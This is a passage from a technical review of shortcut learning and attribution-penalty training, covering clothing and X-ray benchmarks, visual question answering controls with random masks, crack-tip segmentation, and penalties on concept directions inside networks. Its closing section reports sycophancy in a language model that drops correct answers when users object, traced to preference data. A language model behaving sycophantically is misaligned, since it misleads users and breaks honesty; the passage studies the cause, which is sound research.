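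### Where the maps changed

Invariance and Alignment raised attribution mass the most. The increase was clearest for the input gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients. The last two both average input gradients, so their agreement with the guided method adds little evidence. The increase was weaker and less consistent for occlusion, LIME and SHAP, which alter the image and run the network again. Their much weaker support for the improvement is in line with the small gains in accuracy.

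Of the four objectives, Sufficiency did the most to reduce reliance on patches and backgrounds, but it improved the maps only modestly. A developer who compared the objectives by attribution mass would therefore have preferred Invariance or Alignment. Chen and colleagues, whose search-based penalty also improved maps, describe their result as alignment with a prior, not as proof that the model's evidence is causally grounded.

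### The same separation on X-rays

In an earlier study, *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) found that networks' saliency maps did not match their behaviour on real medical images. They built two tasks from public X-ray collections. The first task was to recognise an enlarged heart, and 90% of the training patients with one came from one of two sources. The second was to recognise pneumonia, and 90% of the training patients with it had been X-rayed from the same direction. The test images reversed both correlations. The masks were a circle that excluded the edges of the image in the first task, and boxes around the signs of pneumonia in the second.

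One method trained the network on images with the pixels outside the mask shuffled. Another, ActDiff, gave the network both the full and the shuffled image and penalised the distance between its internal activations for the two. The table compares these two methods with GradMask and the 2017 penalty. Overlap is the intersection over union between the mask and the strongest input gradients. All figures are averages over ten seeds.

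| Training | Heart: AUROC | Heart: overlap | Pneumonia: AUROC | Pneumonia: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Shuffled outside the mask | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| 2017 penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

On pneumonia, ActDiff raised AUROC from 0.20, well below chance, to 0.68, while the overlap between its maps and the boxes fell slightly. Overlap also fell when measured with occlusion maps, from 0.08 to 0.04. GradMask had the best overlap, but its AUROC was no better than chance. That was still far above 0.20, so GradMask probably weakened the shortcut without teaching the network to recognise the disease. On the heart task, ActDiff and GradMask improved both measures, but the highest AUROC came with one of the lowest overlaps.

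Viviano and colleagues suggest why a better network can have a worse map. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so a filter learned inside the mask can also respond to similar structures outside it. A mask also cannot remove the effect of the X-ray's direction, which changes how the whole chest looks. In a simpler test with drawn crosses and a box in one corner, overlap and AUROC did rise together. Success on such an artificial task is weak evidence that an attribution check will work on medical images.

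The masks also lowered performance when pneumonia no longer correlated with the direction of the X-ray. Ordinary training reached an AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.60 for ActDiff and 0.50 for training on shuffled images.

### Why faithfulness can fall as behaviour improves

On the clothing benchmark, the faithfulness score was not a reliable way to decide which improved maps to believe, because it tracked neither the maps nor the model's behaviour. Invariance and Alignment raised the score in some settings, mainly for gradient-based maps, while Sufficiency often lowered it. With backgrounds at a correlation of 0.95, Sufficiency improved accuracy and shifted reliance to the clothing, but the faithfulness score fell for all six attribution methods. With patches at 0.95, the four objectives together improved accuracy, reliance and attribution mass, but faithfulness again fell. Ying and colleagues,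 however, found that plausible explanations went with correct answers only when the explanations were also faithful.

These results are less contradictory than they look, because a faithfulness score compares the map with whatever the network currently uses, right or wrong. In the simplest cases, the measurements would come out as follows:

| Network relies on | Map highlights | Attribution mass | Faithfulness | Accuracy with patch randomised |
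|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Patch | Low | High | Low |
| Patch | Clothing | High | Low | Low |
| Clothing | Clothing | High | High | High |
| Clothing | Patch | Low | Low | High |

The network in the first row does what the training should prevent, yet its map is perfectly faithful. Real networks mix the two kinds of evidence. Suppose the clothing accounts for 10% of a network's evidence and 10% of its map. If guidance raises the clothing's share of the evidence to 40% and its share of the map to 80%, both the network and its attribution mass have improved, but the map, which was accurate before, now overstates the role of the clothing by 40 percentage points. According to Dembinsky and colleagues, the patch result arose because the map changed more than the behaviour did.

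A faithfulness score can also be lower for one model than another when both attribution maps are exactly right. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, compare two linear models with four inputs, all equal to 1. The first model gives them weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second gives them 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Both models output 1, and the true attributions are the weights. Removing the inputs one by one, most important first, lowers the first model's output by a running total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0, an average of 0.75. For the second model, the average is 0.90. The second model's attributions score higher only because that model puts most of its weight on one input.

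The same thing happens with the score used on the clothing benchmark. If a network recognises a patch covering less than 5% of the image and changes its prediction as soon as the patch is gone, a perfect map scores 5.51 over 20 steps. If the network instead uses clothing that covers 30% of the image and changes its prediction when half of the clothing is gone, a perfect map scores only 3.64, because the prediction stays the same for the first two steps of one sequence and changes three steps earlier in the other. Learning to use the object instead of a small patch could therefore lower the score even when the map is perfect.

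This account fits patches better than backgrounds, since a background already covers more of the image than the clothing does. For backgrounds, a change in how the network reacts to damaged images may matter more. Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, compared two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, as detectors of toxic comments. The models classified comments about equally well, with F1 scores of 90.3 for BERT and 90.7 for RoBERTa. Hiding the most important words one by one never changed RoBERTa's prediction in 86% of the comments, compared with 9% for BERT, so RoBERTa had a much lower faithfulness score, 11.8 against 30.4. But most of the comments were inoffensive, and removing words from an inoffensive comment seldom makes it toxic. RoBERTa's stability was arguably a strength, but it lowered a score meant to measure how faithful the explanation was.

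Sufficiency might have a similar effect, because it trains the network to classify images that are mostly a single flat colour. If the network's prediction also takes longer to change when part of the clothing disappears, Mᵢ stays at 1 through the most heavily weighted steps. In the main results, the test replaced pixels with the same average colour that Sufficiency uses in training, so only the guided network had been trained on images altered in this way. A second version of the test added random noise to the pixels instead and led to similar conclusions, so training with that colour cannot be the whole explanation.

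The choice of replacement can distort a faithfulness score even without such training. Working with time series, Šimić and colleagues found that minimal changes to any features could drop predicted probabilities from 1 to 0, because the altered data no longer resembled the training data. They recommend using several kinds of replacement, and found that the best choice depends partly on what the model has learned to rely on, which guidance is meant to change. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) proposes fine-tuning every model on texts with hidden words, so that the test inputs resemble its training data. DFKI, the German research centre where Dembinsky and colleagues work, lists a similar technique in its online catalogue of explanation metrics, but warns that it may make the test reflect the causes of the prediction less accurately.

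Faithfulness scores are therefore better suited to comparing attribution methods on one network than to comparing a guided network with an unguided one. Edin and colleagues make comparisons between models fairer by rescaling each score between the lowest and highest values that any ordering of the inputs could produce for that model. After rescaling, both of their linear models get the highest possible score.

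### How far the benchmark results reach

The clothing images are synthetic, with one known shortcut at a time and an exact mask. Only the input gradient guided the training, and other attribution methods might give a different balance between the attribution maps and the model's behaviour. Each objective's weight was tuned alone before the four were combined, so the results may understate what the combination can do.

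Dembinsky and colleagues chose the best of five values of λ by accuracy on images with a randomised shortcut and reported the gain on those same images, which can inflate the gain. If none of the five values had any effect, and each measured accuracy had an independent error with a standard deviation of one point, the best measured accuracy would be about 1.2 points too high on average. An average gain of 1.6 points could therefore be partly luck. The same bias accounts for a smaller share of Sufficiency's 4.8-point gain. A developer whose data all contain the shortcut could not choose λ this way, and choosing it by attribution mass did not reliably recover the gains in accuracy.

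### Targets taken from physics

Dembinsky and colleagues argue that attribution constraints can still work when the marked evidence is causally grounded and fits the process that generated the data. As an example, they cite *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations*, in which Talies, Breitbarth and Melching (2025) trained a network to locate the tip of a fatigue crack from measurements of how the surface of an aluminium sheet moves under load. These measurements are noisy along the crack, and an ordinary network tends to focus there. Fracture mechanics predicts high stress in a characteristic region around the tip, so the team trained the network to make its attribution map match that region, using Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, to compute the map.

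They also trained networks towards deliberately misleading targets in the corners of the image. Each row below averages ten networks. Loss measures the error in marking the tip. Reliability is the share of images in which the network marks exactly one connected region, using images from an experiment with a different specimen and load. The last column measures how well the prediction holds up as the highest-attribution pixels are removed, so a lower value means a more faithful attribution map.

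| Target for the map | Loss | Reliability | Deletion score, before → after guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-stress region, sharp edge | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.51 → 0.36 |
| High-stress region, graded | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.47 → 0.31 |
| Square in one corner | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.47 → 0.59 |
| Two corners, graded | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.52 → 0.55 |
| None | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.60 |

Both physical targets made the maps more faithful and lowered the loss by a statistically significant amount compared with the unguided and misled networks. This is good evidence that the content of the target matters. The misleading targets made the maps less faithful, as one would expect if the map moved to a corner while the network kept using the area around the crack. Yet the misled networks located the tip at least as well as the unguided ones. Talies and colleagues think even a bad target helped by drawing the network away from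 the noise along the crack.

The evidence on new data is mixed. The sharp-edged target had the highest reliability, but the graded one, which comes from the same physics, had the lowest and varied widely between runs. Reliability also doesn't depend on where the marked region is, because the new images had no labels. A network that always marked a single spot in the wrong place would have a reliability of 1.

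This study and the clothing benchmark must differ in more than the soundness of their masks. A shirt alone determines its label, so its outline is as sound as a mask can be. The two studies also guided different kinds of map, but the more important difference may be what the network has to stop using. Noise along a crack makes the tip harder to locate, so ignoring the noise can lower both the prediction loss and the attribution loss. Ignoring a patch that matches the class 95% of the time, however, raises the prediction loss on the training images.

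## Whether accuracy gains come from the marked regions

Talies and colleagues' crack-tip networks did at least as well with a misleading target as with no target, so some of the benefit of guidance did not depend on where the target was. Any accuracy gain from an attribution penalty could likewise come from something other than the marked regions. The penalty changes the loss, often in a separate round of fine-tuning, and that can alter a network regardless of what the mask contains.

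A simple control separates the two effects. The experimenter repeats the training with the same network, loss and settings, but with masks that mark wrong or random regions. The gain then splits into two parts:

human masks − no masks = (random masks − no masks) + (human masks − random masks)

Shuffling the explanations a model is trained on separates the effect of marking the right regions from the effect of the extra training. When Stacey and colleagues did this on text, their gain disappeared. For models that answer questions about pictures, the gain remained under the same control.

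### HINT and SCR

In visual question answering, a model receives an image and a question and chooses from a fixed list of answers. It can often guess the answer from the question alone. For example, about 40% of the training questions that begin with "what sport" have the answer "tennis". Masking parts of the image can't remove this shortcut, because it comes from the question's wording. Researchers instead tried to get models to rely less on the shortcut by making them more sensitive to the relevant parts of the image, a property they call visual grounding. The usual test is VQA-CPv2, which rearranges the standard VQAv2 dataset so that the common answers to each type of question differ between training and test.

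Two methods reported large gains on it. Both start from a network called UpDn, which receives a list of detected objects, usually 36, each described by a vector v of 2,048 numbers. The attribution of object i for answer a is the gradient of the answer's score f(a), summed over the object's vector:

S(a, i) = Σⱼ ∂f(a)/∂vᵢⱼ

In *Taking a HINT*, Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019) ranked the objects by human attention, recorded as people sharpened regions of a blurred image until they could answer the question. HINT compares this ranking with the one S gives for the correct answer. For every pair of objects that S orders differently from people, it adds the difference between their attributions to the loss. Human attention maps existed for only about 6% of the data, yet accuracy rose by seven points to 46.7%. Selvaraju and colleagues credited the gain to better grounding, and people in their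 study judged the HINT-trained models more trustworthy.

The other method is SCR, from Wu and Mooney (2019), in *Self-Critical Reasoning for Robust Visual Question Answering*. They had noticed that a network can connect the right object with the right answer and still prefer a wrong answer. Asked what a man is eating, UpDn answered "hot dog", a frequent answer in training, although its attribution was highest on a banana. SCR therefore has two loss terms. Let I be a set of six objects that probably matter, and a* the correct answer:

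L₁ = minᵢ∈I Σₖ∉I max(S(a*, k) − S(a*, i), 0)

L₂ = Σₐ∈B w(a) · (S(a, i*) − S(a*, i*))

L₁ is zero once some object in I, called i*, affects the correct answer at least as much as every object outside I does. The set B contains up to five wrong answers that the model ranks above the correct one, and L₂ reduces their sensitivity to i*. The weight w(a) is small for near-synonyms of the correct answer, such as "cattle" for "cow".

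SCR reached 49.5% with objects taken from people's written explanations and 49.1% with human attention maps. It reached 48.5% with no human annotation, by matching nouns in the question and answer to detected objects. Human guidance evidently added at most one point over this automatic procedure.

### The same training with wrong regions

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, repeated both methods with three kinds of wrong guidance. The first marked irrelevant regions by replacing each human importance score s with 1 − s. The other two used random scores, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 either once or again in every pass through the data. They also tested a penalty that uses no regions. All figures are accuracies in per cent, averaged over five runs. The random rows use scores drawn once.

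| Training | VQA-CPv2, training | VQA-CPv2, test | Test, yes/no questions | Test, "other" questions | VQAv2, validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UpDn alone | 84.0 | 40.1 | 41.1 | 47.2 | 64.4 |
| HINT, human regions | 73.9 | 48.2 | 65.2 | 47.5 | 61.3 |
| HINT, irrelevant regions | 71.2 | 48.0 | 67.2 | 47.1 | 60.3 |
| HINT, random regions | 72.0 | 48.1 | 66.9 | 46.9 | 59.5 |
| SCR, human regions | 75.9 | 49.1 | 70.3 | 48.0 | 61.3 |
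| SCR, irrelevant regions | 75.7 | 49.2 | 73.4 | 46.4 | 59.1 |
| SCR, random regions | 70.0 | 49.1 | 74.7 | 45.1 | 61.4 |
| Penalty without regions | 78.0 | 48.9 | 69.8 | 47.8 | 62.6 |

Of HINT's 8.1-point gain, 8.0 points came from the extra training and 0.1 from the human regions. The human regions contributed nothing to SCR's gain. When the random scores were redrawn in every pass, HINT reached 48.1% and SCR reached 49.2%, so the gains did not depend on consistent guidance.

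Statistical tests found a difference between every variant and UpDn, but none among the variants of either method. The HINT model trained on human regions also matched the other HINT variants, in being right or wrong, on 90% to 92% of the test questions. Shrestha and colleagues think this suggests that all the variants work in much the same way. However, the two random variants matched on 97%, so training on human regions did change which questions the model got right, without changing its overall accuracy.

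HINT's loss suggests that random guidance might train the network towards a flat sensitivity map. If the ranking is random and changes constantly, any pair of objects is in the wrong order half the time. The expected loss is then half the sum of |S(a*, i) − S(a*, k)| over all pairs, which is smallest when the network is equally sensitive to every object. Training towards a flat map thus produced the same accuracy as training towards a human one.

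### Forgetting the usual answers

Shrestha and colleagues explain the gains as regularisation, meaning that the extra loss keeps the network from fitting the training answers so closely. Suppose that "no" is correct for 80% of the training questions of some type, and that the image, as the network reads it, points to the right answer 70% of the time. Always answering "no" scores 80% in training but only 20% on a test with the proportions reversed. A network that answers from the image alone scores 70% on both. Regularisation that moves a network from the first strategy to the second therefore raises its test accuracy, even though the network reads the image no better than before. The network does rely more on the image, but this change doesn't require marked regions.

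The breakdown by question type supports this account. Almost all of the improvement on VQA-CPv2 is on yes/no questions, where the more common answer changes from "no" in training to "yes" in the test. Counting questions, which depend heavily on finding the right objects, stayed between 11% and 14% under every method. On VQAv2, where the usual answers are the same in training and test, HINT and SCR lowered accuracy.

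Shrestha and colleagues tested the account directly by fine-tuning UpDn with a second loss that treats every answer as wrong. The model reached 48.9% accuracy when this loss was applied to a fixed 1% of the training data. Minimizing the combined loss would not in itself improve accuracy. If an answer is correct with probability q, the ordinary loss is lowest when the network gives it a score of q, and the sum of the two losses is lowest at q/2, so every score is halved and the ranking of the answers stays the same. The improvement must therefore come from how a short round of fine-tuning disturbs the pretrained network.

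Human regions had one advantage that the overall scores don't show. On "other" questions, which have many possible answers, SCR scored 48.0% with human regions and 45.1% with random ones, while random regions did better on yes/no questions. But using the penalty without regions scored 47.8% on "other" questions, so human regions added only 0.2 points, and most of the gap came from random regions lowering the score.

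Shrestha and colleagues also argue that a properly grounded model would improve on the training data as well as the test data, so they treat the drop in training accuracy as evidence against grounding. This argument is weaker than the one from the control because, in the example above, any network that stops using the proportions loses training accuracy, whether it stops because of regularisation or because it uses the image well.

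### Most correct answers remained badly grounded

HINT moved the attributions closer to human judgments of importance. The rank correlation between attributions and human importance on VQA-CPv2 was 0.01 for UpDn, 0.10 for HINT with human regions, about 0.05 with random regions and slightly below zero with irrelevant ones. These models had nearly the same accuracy despite the differences in their attributions.

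The correlation of 0.10 is still low. Shrestha and colleagues counted a correct answer as badly grounded if the object with the highest attribution was not among the three most relevant. 70% of HINT's correct answers and 80% of SCR's were badly grounded, even though both methods used human-marked regions in training. An object picked at random from 36 would fail about 92% of the time, so both methods beat chance. But if the gradients are faithful, most of their correct answers did not depend chiefly on what people had marked.

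### Gains that random masks do not reproduce

Ying and colleagues accepted the criticism and used random masks to test their own method, VisFIS. VisFIS combines the four objectives that Dembinsky and colleagues later tested on the clothing benchmark. The table shows UpDn's accuracy in per cent on test sets with changed answer frequencies. CLEVR-XAI consists of computer-generated scenes, and the other two collections use photographs.

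| Training | CLEVR-XAI | GQA | VQA-HAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 36.8 | 31.8 | 28.8 |
| Random objects hidden | 39.1 | 31.7 | 29.3 |
| HINT | 38.0 | 32.0 | 27.4 |
| SCR | 37.3 | 31.6 | 28.3 |
| VisFIS, human masks | 43.8 | 34.9 | 31.2 |
| VisFIS, random masks | 33.3 | 29.9 | 27.5 |

VisFIS did worse with random masks than training on labels alone did, so its gains depend on which regions the masks mark. The 10.5-point difference between human and random masks on CLEVR-XAI overstates the benefit of human masks, however, because random masks do harm of their own. A random mask can hide the object the question is about while training still requires the right answer, or leave that object visible while training requires an undecided one. A fairer baseline hides random objects without any human guidance, and VisFIS gained 4.7 points over it. HINT and SCR gained little or nothing, in agreement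 with Shrestha and colleagues.

A loss on the map alone can also raise accuracy. Aligning the gradients with the human masks increased accuracy on CLEVR-XAI from 36.8% to 41.6%, a larger gain than any objective achieved on the clothing benchmark. The full VisFIS model was more accurate than the aligned one, but its maps were less plausible than those of the model trained only on labels. The rank correlation with human importance was 0.29 for labels only, 0.37 with alignment and 0.23 for VisFIS. Across all the models, the correlation between average plausibility and accuracy was only 0.14, with a margin of error of 0.19.

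Ying and colleagues found a closer relationship in four million individual predictions from CLEVR-XAI. They graded each explanation's faithfulness by hiding or keeping the objects it ranked highest. Among the most faithful explanations, the chance of a correct answer rose from about one in eight for the least plausible to about nine in ten for the most plausible. Among unfaithful explanations, plausibility made essentially no difference. They infer that mask training works by making faithful explanations more plausible, but concede that the trends need not be causal. For example, an easy question about one conspicuous object could produce both a right answer and a plausible explanation.

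For each model, Ying and colleagues measured accuracy with only the relevant objects visible, uncertainty with only irrelevant objects visible, and stability when irrelevant objects changed. They then tried to predict accuracy under changed answer frequencies. Ordinary test accuracy alone had a correlation of 0.863 with this accuracy. Adding the three measures gave 0.852, and adding plausibility and faithfulness gave 0.861. They therefore do not recommend these measures as indicators of how a model will generalise.

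### Whether the human regions were right to begin with

Another defence is that many of the regions labelled relevant in the "human" condition may have been wrong, in which case random regions would do about as well. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, checked this on GQA, whose annotations list the objects needed for each question. The object detector had supplied all the necessary information for only 30% of the training questions. Earlier studies had also matched human regions to detected objects by position alone, which marked an average of 5.4 objects per question as relevant, compared with 2.6 when the object's name and attributes had to match too.

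Reich and Schultz replaced the usual vectors with ones built from words for each object's name and attributes, which let them insert missing facts into the training images. They left the detector's descriptions of the test images unchanged and separately examined the test questions for which the detector had found everything relevant. On those questions, with changed answer frequencies, VisFIS's gain over UpDn grew from 1.7 to 6.3 points after the missing facts were added. HINT went from 1.1 points below UpDn to 1.6 above it, and SCR's gain grew from 0.2 to 1.8. Matching by content also worked better than matching by position, which supports the idea that the choice of region matters.

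Two of Reich and Schultz's other results limit this defence. Correcting the training images raised UpDn's accuracy by 6.6 points without any grounding loss term, a larger gain than any grounding method produced when added afterwards. On VQA-HAT, which uses questions written by people about photographs, they found no consistent benefit from the correction. Grounding improved markedly for some methods, but their accuracy did not improve to match. They point out that VQA-HAT's annotations are much sparser and that its questions often draw on common sense, so the relevant objects are harder to define.

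In a later paper, *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (2024), Reich and Schultz argue that a test of grounding should make correct answers impossible without it. VQA-CPv2 fails this standard, since UpDn answered 36% of the questions correctly with bad grounding and only 14% correctly with good grounding. Higher accuracy on such a test does not show that grounding has improved, as Shrestha and colleagues had said of HINT and SCR.

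Their alternative, GQA-AUG, changes the evidence so that the correct answer changes too. For a question whose answer is "cat", they edit the cat's vector to describe a dog or a bird and keep the question the same. UpDn scored 40.1% on the original questions and 16.3% on the edited ones. Training on corrected images nearly quadrupled its accuracy on the edited questions, to 64.4%, but raised its accuracy on the original questions only to 41.7%. The improvement shows that a network can learn to use the relevant objects, but it came from better training images, not from a penalty on attributions.

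### Training that never shows the shortcut

Viviano and colleagues used a different control on their X-rays. They trained on images shuffled outside the mask, which keeps the masks but drops the attribution loss. The control's results are easier to interpret in their task with drawn crosses, because everything in the picture is known.

Each picture contained one or two crosses, and the network had to tell which. In the 500 training pictures, a small box appeared in the bottom left corner when there was one cross and in the bottom right when there were two. The validation and test pictures reversed this rule. An ordinary network quickly learned the position of the box, and its validation AUROC fell to 0. GradMask and the 2017 penalty stopped the network from following the box, but training was unstable and the network never reached the best performance. ActDiff, the penalty on internal activations,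 solved the task. With all three methods, the maps moved away from the box as AUROC improved.

The network trained on shuffled pictures also solved the task, but its maps still marked the box. It had never seen an intact box in training, so it could not have learned that the box's position predicts the label. As on the X-rays, filters learned from the area inside the mask may respond to similar shapes outside it. The box may then affect the score by about the same amount whichever corner it is in, which would give it a nonzero attribution even though it doesn't help separate the classes. An attribution check would then wrongly reject this network for using the box's position as a shortcut.

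On the X-rays, too, training on shuffled images raised AUROC but slightly lowered overlap. The resulting network's maps for enlarged hearts emphasised the shoulders even more than the ordinary network's maps did. When hospital and disease were unrelated, GradMask raised the overlap for hearts from 0.48 to 0.55, but AUROC only from 0.93 to 0.94. Across all methods and random seeds, overlap and AUROC were clearly related on the crosses but not on the X-rays. Viviano and colleagues caution that their results, which come from small medical datasets with large shifts, cannot rule out a relationship elsewhere.

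Some of the gains on X-rays also depended on the validation data. Viviano and colleagues had chosen each penalty's weight using validation images in which the shortcut was reversed, as it was in the test images. When they instead used validation images with the same correlation as the training images, they set the weights to 1. On pneumonia, ActDiff's AUROC then dropped from 0.68 to 0.33, below the 0.37 of ordinary training. On enlarged hearts, GradMask still reached 0.74 and training on shuffled images reached 0.78, compared with 0.64 for ordinary training.

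Another of their results suggests that the penalty may not have caused ActDiff's gain on pneumonia. In a wider search for settings, the best penalty weight was about 10⁻¹², with an AUROC of 0.71. A term multiplied by 10⁻¹² should hardly influence training, though Viviano and colleagues suspect that the penalty has a strong effect even at tiny weights because the pneumonia masks are small. Other differences from the ordinary network seem more likely causes, such as a learning rate almost 600 times lower or the shuffled copies that also passed through the network. Repeating the run without the penalty would show whether it contributed to the gain.

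### Weight decay and the number of masks

If a penalty improves accuracy through its masks, training with fewer masks should reduce the gain. Ghitu and colleagues, who proposed the R4 objective, tested this on their own and earlier methods by varying only the share of training images with masks. To their surprise, worst-group accuracy hardly changed for any method that also used weight decay.

They then varied weight decay and the share of masks together. On Decoy MNIST, the accuracy of most methods did not depend on the share of masks but fell quickly as weight decay moved away from its tuned value. The exception was Cert-R4, the version with guaranteed bounds. It needed no weight decay and failed only when it had no masks.

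On Decoy DERM, the skin images with coloured corner patches, accuracy fell slightly for most methods as masks became scarcer. Ghitu and colleagues conclude that weight decay still plays a "huge role" there, especially for the 2017 penalty, and call it one of the most critical settings. Their evidence is less clear than for the digits, because accuracy varied little with either setting, which would also happen if neither had much effect.

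Their main experiment on scarce masks only partly avoids the problem. They reduced weight decay in proportion to the share of masks, and the 2017 penalty's accuracy then dropped rapidly as masks were removed. Since both changed at once, either the weaker weight decay or the loss of masks could have caused the drop.

Moving the masks to the wrong place is a more direct test. When Ghitu and colleagues did this with R4, worst-group accuracy fell, particularly on the skin images, where the patches are large. Unlike with HINT and SCR, at least part of R4's accuracy therefore depends on where the masks are.

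## Penalising the use of a concept inside the network

A mask cannot isolate a tint over a whole photograph or a language model's habit of agreeing with the user. For shortcuts like these, a developer can apply the attribution penalty to a concept inside the network instead of to pixels or words. Researchers at Goodfire, a company that develops tools for interpreting neural networks, tested this on photographs, chest X-rays and language models (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026, *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*). They also checked whether the instrument used for the penalty could still detect the concept after training.

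### Finding a concept direction

At a chosen layer, a network turns an image x into an activation z = f(x), which is a list of numbers, and the remaining layers turn z into a class score s(z). A *concept direction* is the direction in which z moves when the concept changes. To find it for the background in Waterbirds, Fel and colleagues took 64 birds, showed each one on both water and land, and averaged the difference between the two activations:

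δ = mean of (z_water − z_land), v = δ / ‖δ‖

Every bird appears on both sides, so differences between birds cancel out. The calculation needs no class labels. When exact pairs are unavailable, one can subtract the average activation for examples without the concept from the average for examples with it, provided the two sets are otherwise alike.

A linear probe trained to detect the background also has a direction, but it may be the wrong one to penalise. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, z₁ = T + e and z₂ = e, where T is +1 for water and −1 for land, and e is unrelated variation such as brightness. Changing the background moves only z₁, so the difference of means points along (1, 0). The best probe computes z₁ − z₂, which cancels e and leaves T, so its direction is (1, −1). A class score of z₁ + z₂ equals T + 2e, so it depends on the background, but its slope along the probe's direction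 is zero. A penalty along (1, −1) would therefore miss this dependence, which a penalty along (1, 0) would catch.

When only the final classifier of a pretrained network was trained, penalising the difference of means gave a worst-group accuracy of about 90%, compared with about 80% for the probe's direction. Accuracy also fell as Fel and colleagues turned the penalised direction away from the difference of means. This test is the counterpart of training with wrong masks, and its result indicates that the gain depends on what the direction represents.

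### Two penalties and the ways to satisfy them

The penalty is λ times the average of ν(z, v)², where ν is the attribution of the class score to the concept. The two main versions are:

- gradient: ν = ∇s(z) · v
- gradient times input: ν = (∇s(z) · v) × (z · v)

These apply the input-level formulas to a single direction v. Here ∇s(z) · v is the slope of the score along v, and z · v is the activation's coordinate. Fel and colleagues also tried integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, and three attributions that recompute the score after adding noise to the coordinate, deleting it, or replacing it with another image's coordinate (which they call Shuffle).

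If everything after z is linear, so that s(z) = w · z + b, all seven attributions are zero under the same condition, w · v = 0. But if some layers after z are nonlinear, saturated units can hide a dependence, as they can at the input.

Gradient times input can also reach zero without any change in the slope. Suppose the slope is 2, and the coordinate z · v is 0.5 for water and −0.5 for land. The attribution is then 1 for water and −1 for land. Training can bring both values to zero by flattening the slope, so that the later layers no longer use the background, or by changing the earlier layers until the coordinate is zero for both backgrounds. In the second case the slope is still 2, but the activation no longer represents the background along v. Either change removes the influence of the background along v, but only flattening the slope leaves the background readable by a probe along that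 direction.

The plain gradient penalty puts much less pressure on the earlier layers to drop the concept. In a network of max(0, ·) units, the slope depends on z only through which units are active, so the earlier layers receive no gradient from the penalty. To confirm the role of the coordinate, Fel and colleagues scaled the gradient through z · v. The background remained as readable as in an ordinary model until the scale factor passed a critical value, at which point the original direction abruptly stopped detecting it. Stronger penalties lowered this critical value. A developer who wants to keep the concept readable can therefore block the gradient through the coordinate.

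Doubling every activation and halving the weights applied to it halves the plain gradient attribution without changing any prediction. Gradient times input avoids this weakness because it stays the same under the rescaling.

### Behaviour on birds and X-rays

In Fel and colleagues' version of Waterbirds, all 2,066 training pictures showed waterbirds on water or landbirds on land, so the background predicted the label as well as the bird did. The test set showed 256 other birds on both backgrounds. The experiments trained every layer of DINOv2, a pretrained vision transformer. Ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 51.6%. Penalties on the last layer, with the direction re-estimated every 100 steps, raised this to between 93% and 97.7%. Penalties on a middle layer reached between 85.9% (gradient times input) and 93.8% (Shuffle). Rao and colleagues' best input-level loss gained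 much less on a similar dataset, though with a different network and different annotations.

The 64 pairs supplied information that the labels could not, and methods other than penalties can use it too. When Fel and colleagues kept DINOv2 fixed, all seven penalties exceeded 94%, but deleting the background direction from the activations worked about as well as any of them. As with Chen and colleagues' masks, much of the benefit evidently came from the extra information, whichever method used it. When the whole network was trainable, however, the penalties outperformed the deletion methods at the middle layer.

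The training did not use Grad-CAM, but Grad-CAM maps that had spread over the background before the penalty concentrated on the bird after training with gradient times input. An experiment on ordinary photographs gives more direct evidence of reliance. Fel and colleagues trained two classifiers to recognise chainsaws, one from the saw and the other from the wood being cut. Masking the wood lowered the wood classifier's score by about 75%, while masking the saw barely changed it. Masking the saw lowered the saw classifier's score by about 63%.

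The pneumothorax experiment used 1,152 X-rays from the CheXpert collection. Half showed both a collapsed lung and a chest drain and half showed neither, so the drain predicted the training label perfectly. The experiment trained only a linear classifier on top of a fixed, pretrained X-ray network. Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% with ordinary training and 56.0% when the same classifier was trained on balanced groups. Penalties along an annotated drain direction closed most of this gap, as did methods that deleted the direction.

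Fel and colleagues then tried to find the shortcut without having a person name it. They decomposed the network's activations into 12,288 features and kept the 120 that best separated the two training classes. They used a language model to classify each feature, based on where it responded, as marking a tube or not. In a separate version, the model classified whether the feature marked any cue that was not evidence of pneumothorax. Besides drains, this broader version found electrodes, printed text and image borders. Several penalties along the resulting directions performed as well as or better than balanced training.

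This procedure needed less annotation than the usual approach, but it still needed drain labels. Fel and colleagues used them to balance the 600 X-rays that the directions came from, and to measure the worst-group validation accuracy by which they chose the training settings. The target was low, only slightly above chance. Each test group had 25 patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four points. A classifier with a true accuracy of 70% in every group would, by chance, average only about 60% in its lowest-scoring group. The results support a large repair of the shortcut, but they cannot establish a small advantage over balanced training.

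### Sycophancy without sycophantic examples

Sycophancy here means that a language model abandons its answer when the user objects. It is measured by how often the model changes its answer to a factual multiple-choice question after being told that the answer is wrong. OLMo 3, an openly released language model, becomes more sycophantic during preference training, which uses pairs of replies and raises the probability the model gives to the preferred reply relative to the rejected one.

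Inspecting the data doesn't reveal the cause. A language model acting as judge labelled fewer than 1% of the replies as sycophantic, and more of those were rejected replies than preferred ones. Removing 30,000 pairs selected with a sycophancy direction reduced the behaviour only slightly. The suspected cause is that a large model wrote the preferred replies and a much smaller, far less sycophantic model wrote the rejected ones. Training may transfer this difference even when no single pair shows it.

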